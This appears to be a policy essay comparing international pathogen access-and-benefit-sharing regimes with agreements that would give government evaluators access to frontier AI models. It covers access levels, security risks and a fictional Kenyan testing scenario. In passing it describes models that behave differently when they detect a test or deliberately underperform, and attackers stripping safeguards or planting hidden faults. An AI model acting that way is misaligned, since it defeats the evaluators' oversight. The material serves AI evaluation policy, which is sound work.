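The payments can be very small. Bhutan received $35,539 for access to traditional knowledge, of which $29,096 went directly to the community groups that had provided the knowledge. Consent requirements can also go largely unapplied, and the official review found that many countries had not yet fully implemented their rules on indigenous peoples.

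The argument from consent does little to help a government that wants to test an AI model, because the developer can already refuse. It applies more to what the government might offer in return. Fraud and hospital records describe real people, and recordings of a rare language come from its speakers. A government that trades such records or recordings for evaluator access should ask those people first, even if they would never be paid.

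### Separate negotiations or standard terms for AI

Britain and ten other countries have bodies that test AI models. If each of the 11 negotiated separately with five developers, they would need 55 agreements. If they renegotiated for every new model, and each developer released three a year, they would need 165 agreements a year. With a standard agreement, the 11 countries and five developers could each sign once.

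AI developers also work to a much shorter timetable than vaccine makers. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, twelve weeks later. A delay as long as the French one would have lasted past the release of Mythos 5.1. The EU's cybersecurity agency had a similar problem with Mythos 5, but American restrictions caused at least part of that delay, and a standard contract would not have removed those restrictions.

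The case for agreeing terms in advance is therefore strong, at least for routine testing before release. The PIP contracts show that laboratories can accept fixed terms before anyone knows which virus will appear. Evaluators and developers could likewise agree on confidentiality, security and the minimum length of a test before anyone knows what the next model can do. The Swiss case suggests they should also agree on who counts as the evaluator. If a British institute hires a private company and runs its tests on another company's computers, all three may need permission.

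Standard terms have a drawback for countries with a lot of leverage. India might get more by negotiating its own contract with a developer than by using one that also has to suit 50 other governments, and a common standard may require only what the most reluctant developer will accept. A separate deal also makes sense for unusual work, such as a year-long study of one model's internals. Smaller countries have more to gain from a standard. The CBD Secretariat reports that access requests can require specialists in law, genetics, biotechnology and contract negotiation, and that regulators may have too few of them. Most governments would find it at least as hard to hire people who understand both frontier models and contract law.

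A standard contract also has to replace the separate procedures rather than add to them. The Nagoya Protocol gives way to a specialised agreement on a particular resource, but its members have not settled how to decide which agreements qualify. The CBD Secretariat's *Specialized international access and benefit-sharing instruments in the context of Article 4* (2025) reports that they failed to reach consensus at two successive meetings. Some want the members to approve each agreement against common criteria. Others fear that this would place the Protocol above other treaties and cause delays in a health emergency. A compromise would let each agreement's governing body declare that the agreement qualifies, and the Protocol's members would record the declaration. Until the members decide, a company that has accepted the PIP terms may still face further demands under some national laws.

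Evaluators could have the same trouble with export controls. If the United States required a separate licence each time a foreign institute tested an American model, a standard contract with the developer would save little time. To avoid this delay, the US government would need to approve the contract's terms in advance, though it could keep the power to suspend a test.

Countries would not need identical AI laws for this to work. For pathogens, *Navigating the policy landscape* concludes that predictable links between national systems may be more workable than uniform legislation. Japan and Brazil could regulate AI developers differently and still accept the same application form, proof of an evaluator's security and deadline for an answer.

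## Whether copies and substitutes undo the bargain

Even a quick and clear contract does little for the provider if the other side can get the same thing elsewhere without signing. Indonesia had this problem in 2009, when many countries were supplying H1N1 samples. Genetic sequencing makes the problem worse, because a company can now do much of its work from a copy of a virus's genetic code and may not need anyone's sample.

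### Making a vaccine from published code

Until recently, nobody could separate a pathogen from the genetic information in it. Hampton calls this separation "pathogen dematerialization". A laboratory reads a virus's genetic code and uploads it to a database such as GenBank. A vaccine maker on another continent can then download the code, find the part that codes for a protein on the virus's surface, and design a vaccine that trains the body to recognise that protein. During COVID-19, developers began work from published sequences before they could get physical samples.

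The contracts that promise benefits apply only to physical samples. The Convention on Biological Diversity defines genetic resources as "material", which most readers of the treaty take to exclude data. SMTA 2 covers patients' specimens, viruses isolated from them, modified viruses from WHO's network and some extracted genetic material. A company that works only from genetic data in a database needs none of these, so it owes no benefits. Hampton calls this the "benefit-sharing loophole".

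For influenza the loophole is still small, because the major vaccine makers' contracts with WHO hold even if they use no samples. It will matter more for new companies that never ask WHO for a virus. Such a company may later want a sample to test its vaccine, but it could get one from a country that asks for nothing in return. Promises that bind the whole company have therefore remained more effective as the technology changed than promises tied to each sample.

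Hampton considers several ways to close the loophole and finds problems with all of them. A country can extend its own law to sequence data, as Brazil did in 2015, but companies can then look for similar data in a country with weaker rules. Governments could agree that "material" includes information, but they have been arguing about this since at least 2016. Canada insisted that the Nagoya Protocol covers only physical material, and delegates from poorer countries replied that genetic resources are valuable because of the information they contain.

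Any rule of this kind also requires someone to find out who used which sequence and why. A database user may be curious, designing a drug, or not yet sure what the data will be good for. Hampton concludes that governments should stop using ABS for pathogens.

### The Cali Fund

The members of the Convention tried a compromise in which sequence data would stay free to use and companies that profit from it would pay into a common fund for biodiversity. They agreed on this in December 2022 and settled the terms in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025.

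Under the terms quoted in Van Vooren and Gevrenova's *Resolving Access and Benefit-Sharing from biodiversity*, companies above a certain size should contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. The terms apply to a company that exceeds at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The two rates give the same amount when profit is a tenth of revenue. A drug company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would owe $20 million on its profits but only $10 million on its revenue, so it would presumably pay on revenue.

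The terms list seven sectors: pharmaceuticals, food supplements, cosmetics, animal and plant breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment, and information and scientific services related to sequence data. The last entry ends with "including artificial intelligence", so the list covers a company that sells an AI model for designing proteins. It does not seem to cover a company that sells a general chatbot, unless that company also offers a service related to sequence data.

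Even for companies on the list, the amount owed is hard to work out, because the terms don't make clear whether the 0.1% rate applies to all of a company's revenue or only part of it. Suppose a frontier developer has $20 billion in sales, with 1% from a biology service (both figures are invented). It would owe $20 million on all its revenue but $200,000 on the biology service alone. A young AI company that makes a loss could apparently choose the profit option and pay nothing.

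The point has been academic so far, because the fund has collected almost nothing. The Cali Fund's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) shows contributions of $1,000 by the end of its first year. According to an AFP report, The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), the total had reached $7,085 by October 2026, from three companies:

| Company | Contribution |
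|---|---|
| Prozomix (Britain) | $5,000 |
| E-BIOM (Belgium) | $1,085 |
| TierraViva AI (Britain) | $1,000 |

Two more companies had pledged another $3,571. The fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion a year.

The main reason is that nobody has to pay. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French research institute, told AFP that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Companies also fear paying twice. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, who advise such companies, point out that a company that pays into the fund may still face penalties under national ABS laws. The drug industry's federation blames the fund's design, which it says rests on wrong assumptions about how companies use data to discover medicines.

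The Convention's members met again in Armenia in October 2026. The president's draft decision, the CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would keep the two rates as indicative figures and set up a working group to develop the system further. It would also let the fund issue yearly certificates that give paying companies more legal certainty. The fund could start distributing money before the next conference only if it reached $150 million, more than 20,000 times what it had collected.

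Landry thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure, which is fair, since governments could still make payment compulsory. But its first 20 months suggest that giving access freely and asking for money afterwards works poorly. Strobeyko also wants users to pay after they get access, but the Brazilian law he describes requires payment.

### The annex that holds up the Pandemic Agreement

Governments are trying to write stricter rules for pathogens with pandemic potential. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but no country can sign it until governments finish the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, call this arrangement uncommon in international law. It gives both sides some leverage, since either can hold up the whole agreement.

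About 100 low- and middle-income countries want companies to guarantee vaccines, drugs and tests in return for rapid sharing. High-income countries want open access to sequence data and more flexible commitments from companies. In late 2025, delegates added so much wording that the first draft grew from seven pages to 37. In December, more than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts.

On 1 May 2026, negotiators agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and on 22 May the World Health Assembly extended the talks by a year. Buder notes that the new mandate expressly includes "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", which makes it harder to keep benefit sharing voluntary. In July, the Africa Group and the European Union each presented a design for the whole system.

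### The Africa Group's federated model

*The Federated Model*, the Africa Group's proposal, would close the loophole by not letting anyone take a copy of the data. It would work like this:

1. A national laboratory finds a dangerous virus and gives the sample a permanent identifier. It may send the sample to a reference laboratory abroad, which must first accept a standard contract.
2. When a laboratory sequences the sample, the identifier carries over to the data. The data go to a "node", a computer system that the country chooses. The country can run its own node, share a regional one or use a recognised international host.
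3. WHO runs a central catalogue of what the nodes hold. The catalogue contains no sequences.
4. A researcher who wants to use the data registers once and accepts a data access agreement. A vaccine maker must also sign a contract with WHO, setting aside 10% of its production as a donation and 10% at cost.
5. The researcher sends a question or a program to the node. It runs on the node's own computers, and only the results come back.

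For example, a scientist in Brazil might want to know whether a virus found in Uganda has mutations that make it resistant to a drug. The scientist's program would search the Ugandan data and return a list of mutations, but the full sequence would stay in Uganda. The node would log the query. A user who broke the rules could get a warning or lose access.

European critics worry about delay. The Africa Group replies that such queries take about 5 to 30 minutes, and that a European project already handles genomic data this way across 22 countries. That is fast enough for most research, though a scientist might need to run many queries to do what one download would allow.

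The proposal rules out downloads even in an emergency. In *WHO: Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*, Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) describe a softer rule, under which a country could permit them. Both work with Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports the developing countries in these talks. If many countries permitted downloads, copies would soon circulate again.

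### The European Union's hybrid model

The EU's *PABS Hybrid Model* assumes that pathogens and data will also circulate outside the system. When a country detects a dangerous pathogen, it can send samples to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates, and put the sequence in a database that WHO recognises. It then chooses among three conditions, which the EU compares to traffic lights:

- Green lets a user have the material after accepting a shipping agreement, with no duty to share benefits.
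- Orange requires the user to promise to sign a benefit-sharing contract later.
- Red requires the user to sign that contract before getting access.

Shashikant and Ramakrishnan report that similar choices would apply to sequence data. Users would click to accept terms. Some databases would require users to register, while others would allow anonymous use. Manufacturers that had signed contracts with WHO would owe benefits during international health emergencies and pandemics. Countries could still make separate deals outside the system.

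The EU argues that negotiators should judge this against today's fragmented arrangements, "not against an idealized system" that companies might refuse to join. Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention makes a similar case in *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan 2026). Scientists used several databases with different rules during recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. Finch thinks a hybrid system would best suit this practice, but also wants enforceable duties to share benefits.

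Shashikant and Ramakrishnan object that green access breaks the Pandemic Agreement's promise to put access and benefits on an equal footing. They also consider the orange option weak because it sets no deadline for signing and no penalty for failing to sign. An existing EU regulation sets a deadline in a similar case. They add that if users can stay anonymous, WHO would have to track down thousands of them to find out who owes what. These objections to the details are strong, but a deadline and compulsory registration would answer two of them without abandoning the hybrid design.

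### Whether either design would stop companies going elsewhere

Suppose a company expects to make 100 million doses of a pandemic vaccine. Under the Africa Group's terms, it would set aside 20 million for WHO, half of them free. If ten countries have the virus and nine require a contract, the company can use the tenth country's data and sell every dose as it likes, so the other nine get nothing for requiring a contract.

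The hybrid model allows this openly, because any country can choose green. The federated model is meant to prevent it by giving every node the same rules, but those rules bind only countries that take part. By January 2026, the United States had made 15 separate agreements with developing countries, offering aid and commercial deals in exchange for pathogen samples and outbreak data. A virus that spreads widely will also reach countries that publish its sequence immediately, as happened with COVID-19.

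Keeping the data at the node may be difficult too. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has only about 30,000 letters and fits in a small text file. The proposal would let users receive alignments, which usually display the sequences they compare. Someone could piece the genome together from these results unless the node removed the sequences or limited what users could ask.

Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered the broader objection at the start of the November 2026 session: "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). This is partly right. A company may prefer data with a clear legal history, and it may want the first good sample rather than the tenth. But it is doubtful that it would give up a fifth of its production for that. Love's proposal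 to impose the duty at the point of sale would avoid the problem.

Although their designs differ, both sides want a laboratory network under WHO, recognised databases and contracts with manufacturers. The idea of permanent identifiers now seems widely accepted, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*. But Third World Network reported that negotiators had not agreed that identifiers could replace user registration, and an identifier on a file doesn't show who downloaded it.

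Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO: WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports growing agreement that countries should assess a new pathogen, notify WHO and make samples and data available, but the September session left open the larger question of whether to make this a legal duty. Many developed countries proposed notification within 24 hours. One delegate from a developing country said their country could not accept a duty to share while developed countries refused contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak.

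In November, the Africa Group asked for a discussion of its model. It rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience", a phrase very close to the title of Rourke's criticism of the influenza contracts. The session ran from 2 to 13 November and ended without a finished annex. WHO said members had advanced the negotiations and still intended to finish the annex in time for the assembly in May 2027. If they succeed, countries will still have to sign and ratify the agreement.

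### What open-weight models can replace

Open-weight models partly substitute for the access evaluators want. Evaluators can retrain and inspect these models for as long as they like, which is more than most developers allow with a closed model. Once evaluators have the weights, neither the developer nor its host state can easily take them back.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. If the lag were six months and a leading developer released a closed model every three months, the best open-weight model would match a closed model that was two releases old. The lag may also differ by subject, so an open-weight model could have caught up in programming and still be well behind in biology.

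| What the evaluator wants to know | What an open-weight model can show | What still requires the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI help a novice do something dangerous? | Whether a somewhat older level of ability is enough | Whether the newest model is better at it |
| Do the safeguards work? | How easily someone can remove the safeguards from published weights | Whether the developer's own filters and refusals hold |
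| Is the test itself any good? | Whether it gives consistent results and separates strong models from weak ones | Whether it is hard enough for the newest model |
| What needs fixing before release? | Which defences people may need against similar models | Faults in the new model that its developer can still correct |

Waiting for an open-weight model to catch up has another drawback. Once the model has a dangerous ability, evaluators can study that ability freely, but criminals can also use it, and nobody can recall the released weights.

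Open-weight models are still valuable to a country with little to trade. An institute in Malawi could train its staff on one and develop a test of safeguards in Chichewa. It could then ask a closed developer to let it run the finished test, which is a smaller request than open-ended access and gives the developer something useful. This depends on companies continuing to publish strong models, and they could keep their next ones private, by choice or because their governments tell them to.

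If an open-weight model is about as capable as the older closed models that *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States share, evaluators would gain little from that offer. Governments should then save their bargaining power for early access to new models.

Another closed model is a poor substitute too, because an evaluator can't learn whether Anthropic's safeguards work by testing OpenAI's model.

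### Testing a model where the developer holds it

The federated model closely resembles an arrangement in which evaluators send their tests to the developer's computers and receive only the results. The developer would keep the weights, as a country would keep its sequences. The arrangement might suit AI better than viruses in two ways. A model's full weights are enormous, so ordinary answers are much less likely to reveal them than an alignment is to reveal a short genome. An unreleased model also can't turn up naturally in another country the way a virus can.

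The comparison between viruses and models is weaker when it comes to trust. A virus's sequence stays the same whoever examines it, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and a developer could supply a different version from the one it plans to release. Permanent identifiers might help if evaluators could check that the identifier belonged to the model they were testing.

The Africa Group wants nodes to log every query so that countries can see who uses their data. But if an AI developer logged every test, it could learn the questions and train its next model to do well on them. The European Commission's power to have such logs switched off is therefore useful. An evaluator might accept a record of when it used the model and how much, but not of what it asked. Any system for testing a model in place would have to protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's.

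The federated model would give more control to countries that have often lost control of their resources. Applied to AI, the same design would instead protect companies that already control their models, and evaluators would still depend on those companies to run the tests honestly. The provision for other hosts is more promising, because a developer could place a model with a certified host that both sides trusted, provided the host was secure enough.

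The financial terms for vaccine makers don't apply to AI evaluators. A vaccine maker uses a sequence to make a product, so it can owe WHO part of its production, whereas an evaluator produces findings. But an AI agreement could still adopt the Africa Group's rule for distributing vaccines, which would send them where the need is greatest, whichever country supplied the virus. Evaluators would have to warn the countries most exposed to a danger, whether or not those countries had contributed to the test.

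AI access contracts can have a loophole much like the one Hampton describes. If a contract gives evaluators access only to a named model, the developer can replace that model with a successor the contract doesn't cover. A government with rights only to Mythos 5 would have been testing a superseded model within twelve weeks. To close the loophole, the contract would need to cover every model above an agreed level of ability, much as the influenza contracts still bind vaccine makers that no longer use samples.

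## How deep access can safely go and what an agreement would have to say

A contract that covers every model above an agreed level of ability still has to specify what evaluators may do with those models. "Access" could mean sending a model questions for a week, or retraining it and examining its internals for two months. Evaluators learn more from deeper access, but it also exposes more of the developer's secrets, so the two sides would probably argue over this clause longer than over most others.

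### What evaluators can learn at each level

Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3), which combine black-box, grey-box and white-box access with information about the model and time to test it. Each level includes everything in the one below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Send queries, read its written reasoning, use versions that don't refuse, switch safety filters on and off | Retrain it on the evaluator's own data, see the probability of each possible next word, see how the filters respond | Inspect and change its internal state, retrain it towards any chosen goal, examine the filters directly |
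| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, a list of safeguards and how well the filters perform | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests, settings and connections to other tools | Breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
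| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

AL1 is good for proving that a danger exists but poor for ruling one out. Evaluators who get the model to break into a protected test network have shown that it can, but if it doesn't, they may have asked in the wrong way. Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in every 1,000 attempts at a certain request. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, so evaluators need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. To check 500 such requests, they would need 1.5 million queries.

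AL2 reduces some of this work. When a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, evaluators can read the probability of each letter directly instead of asking the question thousands of times and counting the answers. Longer answers are harder because the model can phrase them in many ways. Evaluators can also retrain the model on their own examples, which gives a better idea of what a determined criminal could achieve.

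At AL3, evaluators can look inside the model for signs that it is deceiving them or deliberately doing badly on a test. These methods have worked well on open models, but Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed one. Their view that AL3 would give the most accurate results is plausible but still untested on the models in dispute.

Evaluators have often had less than even the lowest level of access. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days, taken from the European Union's code of practice, but evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The British and American institutes have had parts of AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of their safety filters and explained how the safeguards worked and where they had known weaknesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also cites the two institutes' tests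 as examples of deeper access.

The most obvious burden on the developer is time. Twenty business days is four weeks, a third of the interval between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. During those weeks, its staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work.

Deeper access can partly make up for a shortage of time, because evaluators who can see word probabilities get more precise results from fewer queries. More documents don't solve this problem, because evaluators with only a week may not have time to use them. Documents also can't replace deeper access to the model. Even with the full training data, evaluators would struggle to find a hidden trigger for bad behaviour if they could only send queries.

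Deeper access also creates security risks. A dishonest evaluator with AL1 could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a real attack. With AL2, word probabilities can reveal the model's size and design, and with AL3 an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 "clearly within reach", because evaluators can do this work through a controlled connection while the model stays on the developer's computers.

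### What could go wrong during a test

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI report published in May, gives the most detailed account of these risks. It draws on 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, and Google supported the project, so developers had some influence on how serious the risks look. But the report opposes the blanket restrictions that a company trying to keep evaluators out would want, and instead recommends precautions suited to each kind of access.

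Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. These are some of their ratings:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
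| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Using the computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They find some risk in every kind of access. Even someone who can only send queries might collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. Access that allows changes to the model's internals is the most dangerous, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a hidden fault that affects every later user.

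This conflicts with Charnock and colleagues' view that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks, because AL2 lets evaluators retrain the model, and Hurel and colleagues count retraining as a way of changing its internals. The disagreement is smaller than it looks if evaluators retrain a separate copy on the developer's computers and the developer deletes it afterwards, since no customer would then use the altered model. An agreement that grants AL2 should require this arrangement.

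Keeping the weights with the developer matters even more. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, which soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. If 11 institutes each held a copy of a model's weights, and each had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%. If the developer keeps the weights, each new institute adds accounts to protect but no new copy.

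Many of the precautions that Hurel and colleagues recommend are ordinary computer security. Accounts should expire automatically, and evaluators should pass a security check before they start and log in with physical security keys. Contracts should require each side to report a breach and require evaluators to destroy data they no longer need. Evaluators who find a dangerous ability should also have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours.

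Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their queries to help catch a thief. This recommendation is harder to accept because evaluators have good reason to hide their questions from the developer. An independent body could keep the full logs and open them only if someone suspected a breach.

Hurel and colleagues consider private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. A state institute may have better security than a small private firm, but it raises another concern for the developer because the institute's government could order it to hand over what it learned.

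Evaluators can also cause harm by accident. The British institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident it disclosed in August, and that it was able to resume most testing by 1 October. An agreement should therefore let an evaluator pause without losing its remaining days of access, though a long pause could still run past a model's release.

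### What institutes may tell one another

A developer that admits one institute will want to know where the findings go next. Lara Thurnherr addresses this in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, which considers what the British and American institutes should pass to the international network. Thurnherr asks whether a leak would help someone build or misuse a more capable model, and whether the information includes company secrets. The answers sort information into three groups:

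| Thurnherr's recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share with the whole network by default | Testing standards and software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Test results after a model's release, detailed testing methods, forecasts of future abilities |
| Withhold from the network, though perhaps share with a trusted ally | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

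A bargain would mainly seek early access and early results, but Thurnherr places both in the most restricted group because the two institutes rely on developers' trust and each new recipient makes a leak more likely. A developer that saw its secrets reach a competitor might stop cooperating.

But the framework starts from the interests of Britain and the United States, and it was written when both had good access. Britain was excluded in September 2026. Thurnherr also expects the companies' goodwill to matter less if the institutes gain legal power to demand information. A condition of sale could therefore move some information into a less restricted group, if the law let a government pass it on.

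Thurnherr argues that the two leading institutes would themselves benefit from sharing. Other institutes could take on some of the work, and developers would face fewer conflicting demands. Common standards would also give developers less reason to move to countries with weak rules. But if every institute used the same methods, they might all miss the same fault, which is a good reason to give a second institute its own access instead of a copy of the first one's results.

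The network has done less joint testing than one might expect from its membership. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The United States took no part in the third, and a search found no later one. Belfield points out that institutes would also need secure systems for exchanging sensitive data.

Some useful information needs less protection than a full test report. A hospital in Nairobi needs to know which program to update, but not how the model broke in. An institute could send such warnings widely before a model's release and withhold the details until later.

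### An illustrative agreement

The terms below are the author's own illustration of a standard agreement. They assume an American developer, a US government that has approved the terms in advance, and an AI safety institute in Kenya. Kenya is a lower-middle-income country and, according to the AI Security Institute's list, the only African member of the network. The middle column follows WHO's texts of SMTA 1, for laboratories in its influenza network, and SMTA 2, for companies and others outside it.

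| Clause | Influenza contracts | Illustrative model-access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | SMTA 1: two laboratories in the network. SMTA 2: WHO and the recipient | The developer and each approved institute |
| Trigger | A transfer of influenza virus with pandemic potential | A plan to release a model above an agreed level of ability, or to use one widely in-house |
| Access level | The physical virus, with no levels | AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for large advances; AL3 by separate agreement. Weights stay with the developer |
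| Time limit | None on studying the virus | 20 business days before release, then 60 days of queries to the same version |
| Confidentiality | No clause in either standard text | The institute protects trade secrets and hazardous details; the developer does not read the test questions |
| Onward sharing | Laboratories in the network may pass on the virus; outsiders normally need an SMTA 2 | Nobody passes on access. Urgent warnings go to exposed countries at once, and findings go to other approved institutes after release |
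| Use of results | SMTA 1: scientists from the supplying laboratory get credit and a chance to take part | The institute publishes a summary. The developer may ask it to remove secrets and hazardous details, but not unfavourable findings |
| Benefits owed | SMTA 2: vaccine makers choose at least two of six options, such as donating vaccine | The developer trains the institute's staff and provides computing power; the institute provides its findings and local fraud records |
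| Default | SMTA 1: WHO can suspend a laboratory, whose existing duties continue. SMTA 2: termination terms left to the parties | Either side may withhold what it still owes. If the US government suspends access, it gives a reason and a review date |
| Disputes | SMTA 1: WHO's director-general may recommend a solution. SMTA 2: binding arbitration | A technical panel rules within five business days; claims for money go to arbitration |

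Suppose the developer plans to release a model called Heron on 7 September 2027. The model, the dates and all the results are imaginary.

- 19 July: The developer notifies the institutes that Heron is above the agreed level. Heron is a large advance on its predecessor, so the Kenyan institute may have AL2.
- 26 July: The institute passes its security check, and the developer opens accounts for four named testers. The institute hands over half of its records of mobile-money fraud, with victims' names removed.
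- 2 August: Testing begins on the developer's computers.
- 11 August: The testers find a weakness in Swahili. They make 200 requests for help with mobile-money fraud in each language, and Heron helps with 6 in English and 58 in Swahili. They tell the developer the same day.
- 20 August: The developer has improved the filter. The testers write 200 new Swahili requests, in case the developer has fixed only the old ones, and 11 succeed.
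- 27 August: The 20 business days end. The developer deletes the retrained copies, and the institute delivers its report and the rest of the records.
- 3 September: The developer's time to comment runs out. It has asked the institute to remove two sample requests that criminals could copy, and the institute agrees.
- 7 September: The developer releases Heron, and the institute publishes its summary. Its testers can send queries to this version until 6 November.

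In this version, the failure rate in Swahili falls from 29% to under 6% before any Kenyan customer can use the model, and the developer gets a better product and records it could not easily find elsewhere. The institute would have found the weakness in Swahili with AL1. It would need AL2 to answer a harder question, such as whether retraining could bring out a dangerous ability that Heron does not normally show.

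Now suppose the US government orders the developer to cut off foreign users on 16 August, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026. The Kenyan institute has had ten of its 20 days. It keeps the second half of its records, and the US government must give it an explanation and a review date. But the developer can still release Heron on 7 September with half the tests undone. If the order had come on 9 August, the institute would have given up half its records before finding the Swahili weakness.

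Dividing the exchange into instalments limits Kenya's loss but can't restore its access. Kenya could delay Heron's launch there, but the developer would lose little unless other countries did the same. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an institute for the whole continent. Such an institute could test models for many countries and spare each the cost of a full team. If those countries also agreed not to admit a model until the institute had finished testing it, the developer would lose more from an interrupted test.

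### Where the copy fails

Some of the influenza terms can't carry over to AI models. SMTA 2 lets a company pass a virus to anyone else who has signed the contract. This mostly helps, because more laboratories can work on a vaccine and withholding the sample wouldn't stop the virus from spreading between people. With a closed model, keeping the weights private is a large part of the protection. If an evaluator passes them on and they leak, a court could award the developer money, but nobody could recall the copies. The illustrative agreement therefore lets evaluators share their findings but not their access.

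The same problem makes AL3 difficult to include in a standard contract. Evaluators might work at the developer's offices, or inside a secure computing environment that lets them run tests without taking the model away. Charnock and colleagues think these environments could eventually allow deeper access, once they handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to run. Until then, a developer could reasonably negotiate AL3 separately with each institute.

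In an AI agreement, the developer would also have to guarantee that the model being tested is the one it will sell. The influenza contracts leave out this kind of guarantee. Under SMTA 1, the laboratory that sends a virus doesn't guarantee the quality of the sample or the accuracy of its data, but the recipient can sequence the virus to check what it received. The Kenyan testers could not easily tell whether the model on the developer's computers was the one it would sell in September, so an inspector would need enough access to compare the two versions.

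WHO's role is even harder to replace. For influenza, it admits laboratories, tracks samples and signs contracts with companies, and no organisation does all this for AI.

The international network is the closest candidate. Britain became its coordinator in late 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance on best practice. The guidance helps institutes agree on how to test, but the network is a forum and can't require a developer to give anyone access. Britain's own institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it plans to develop best practice with developers and is not seeking to impose requirements on them.

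Several organisations could divide WHO's work. Existing arbitration bodies could hear disputes over money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service could certify private testing firms, and a similar service could check the security of foreign institutes. Kenya might object if only British or American officials decided who passed, so the countries seeking access would need a say in the standard.

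Leverage is the hardest part to supply. WHO can offer companies virus samples, but an AI body would have no models and, at first, nothing else a developer needed. Its members could give it leverage, for example by releasing their fraud records through it only to developers that kept their promises, or by making access to their markets conditional on its tests. It could then press a developer to readmit the Kenyan institute and pass the resulting warnings to Malawi, which had nothing to trade.
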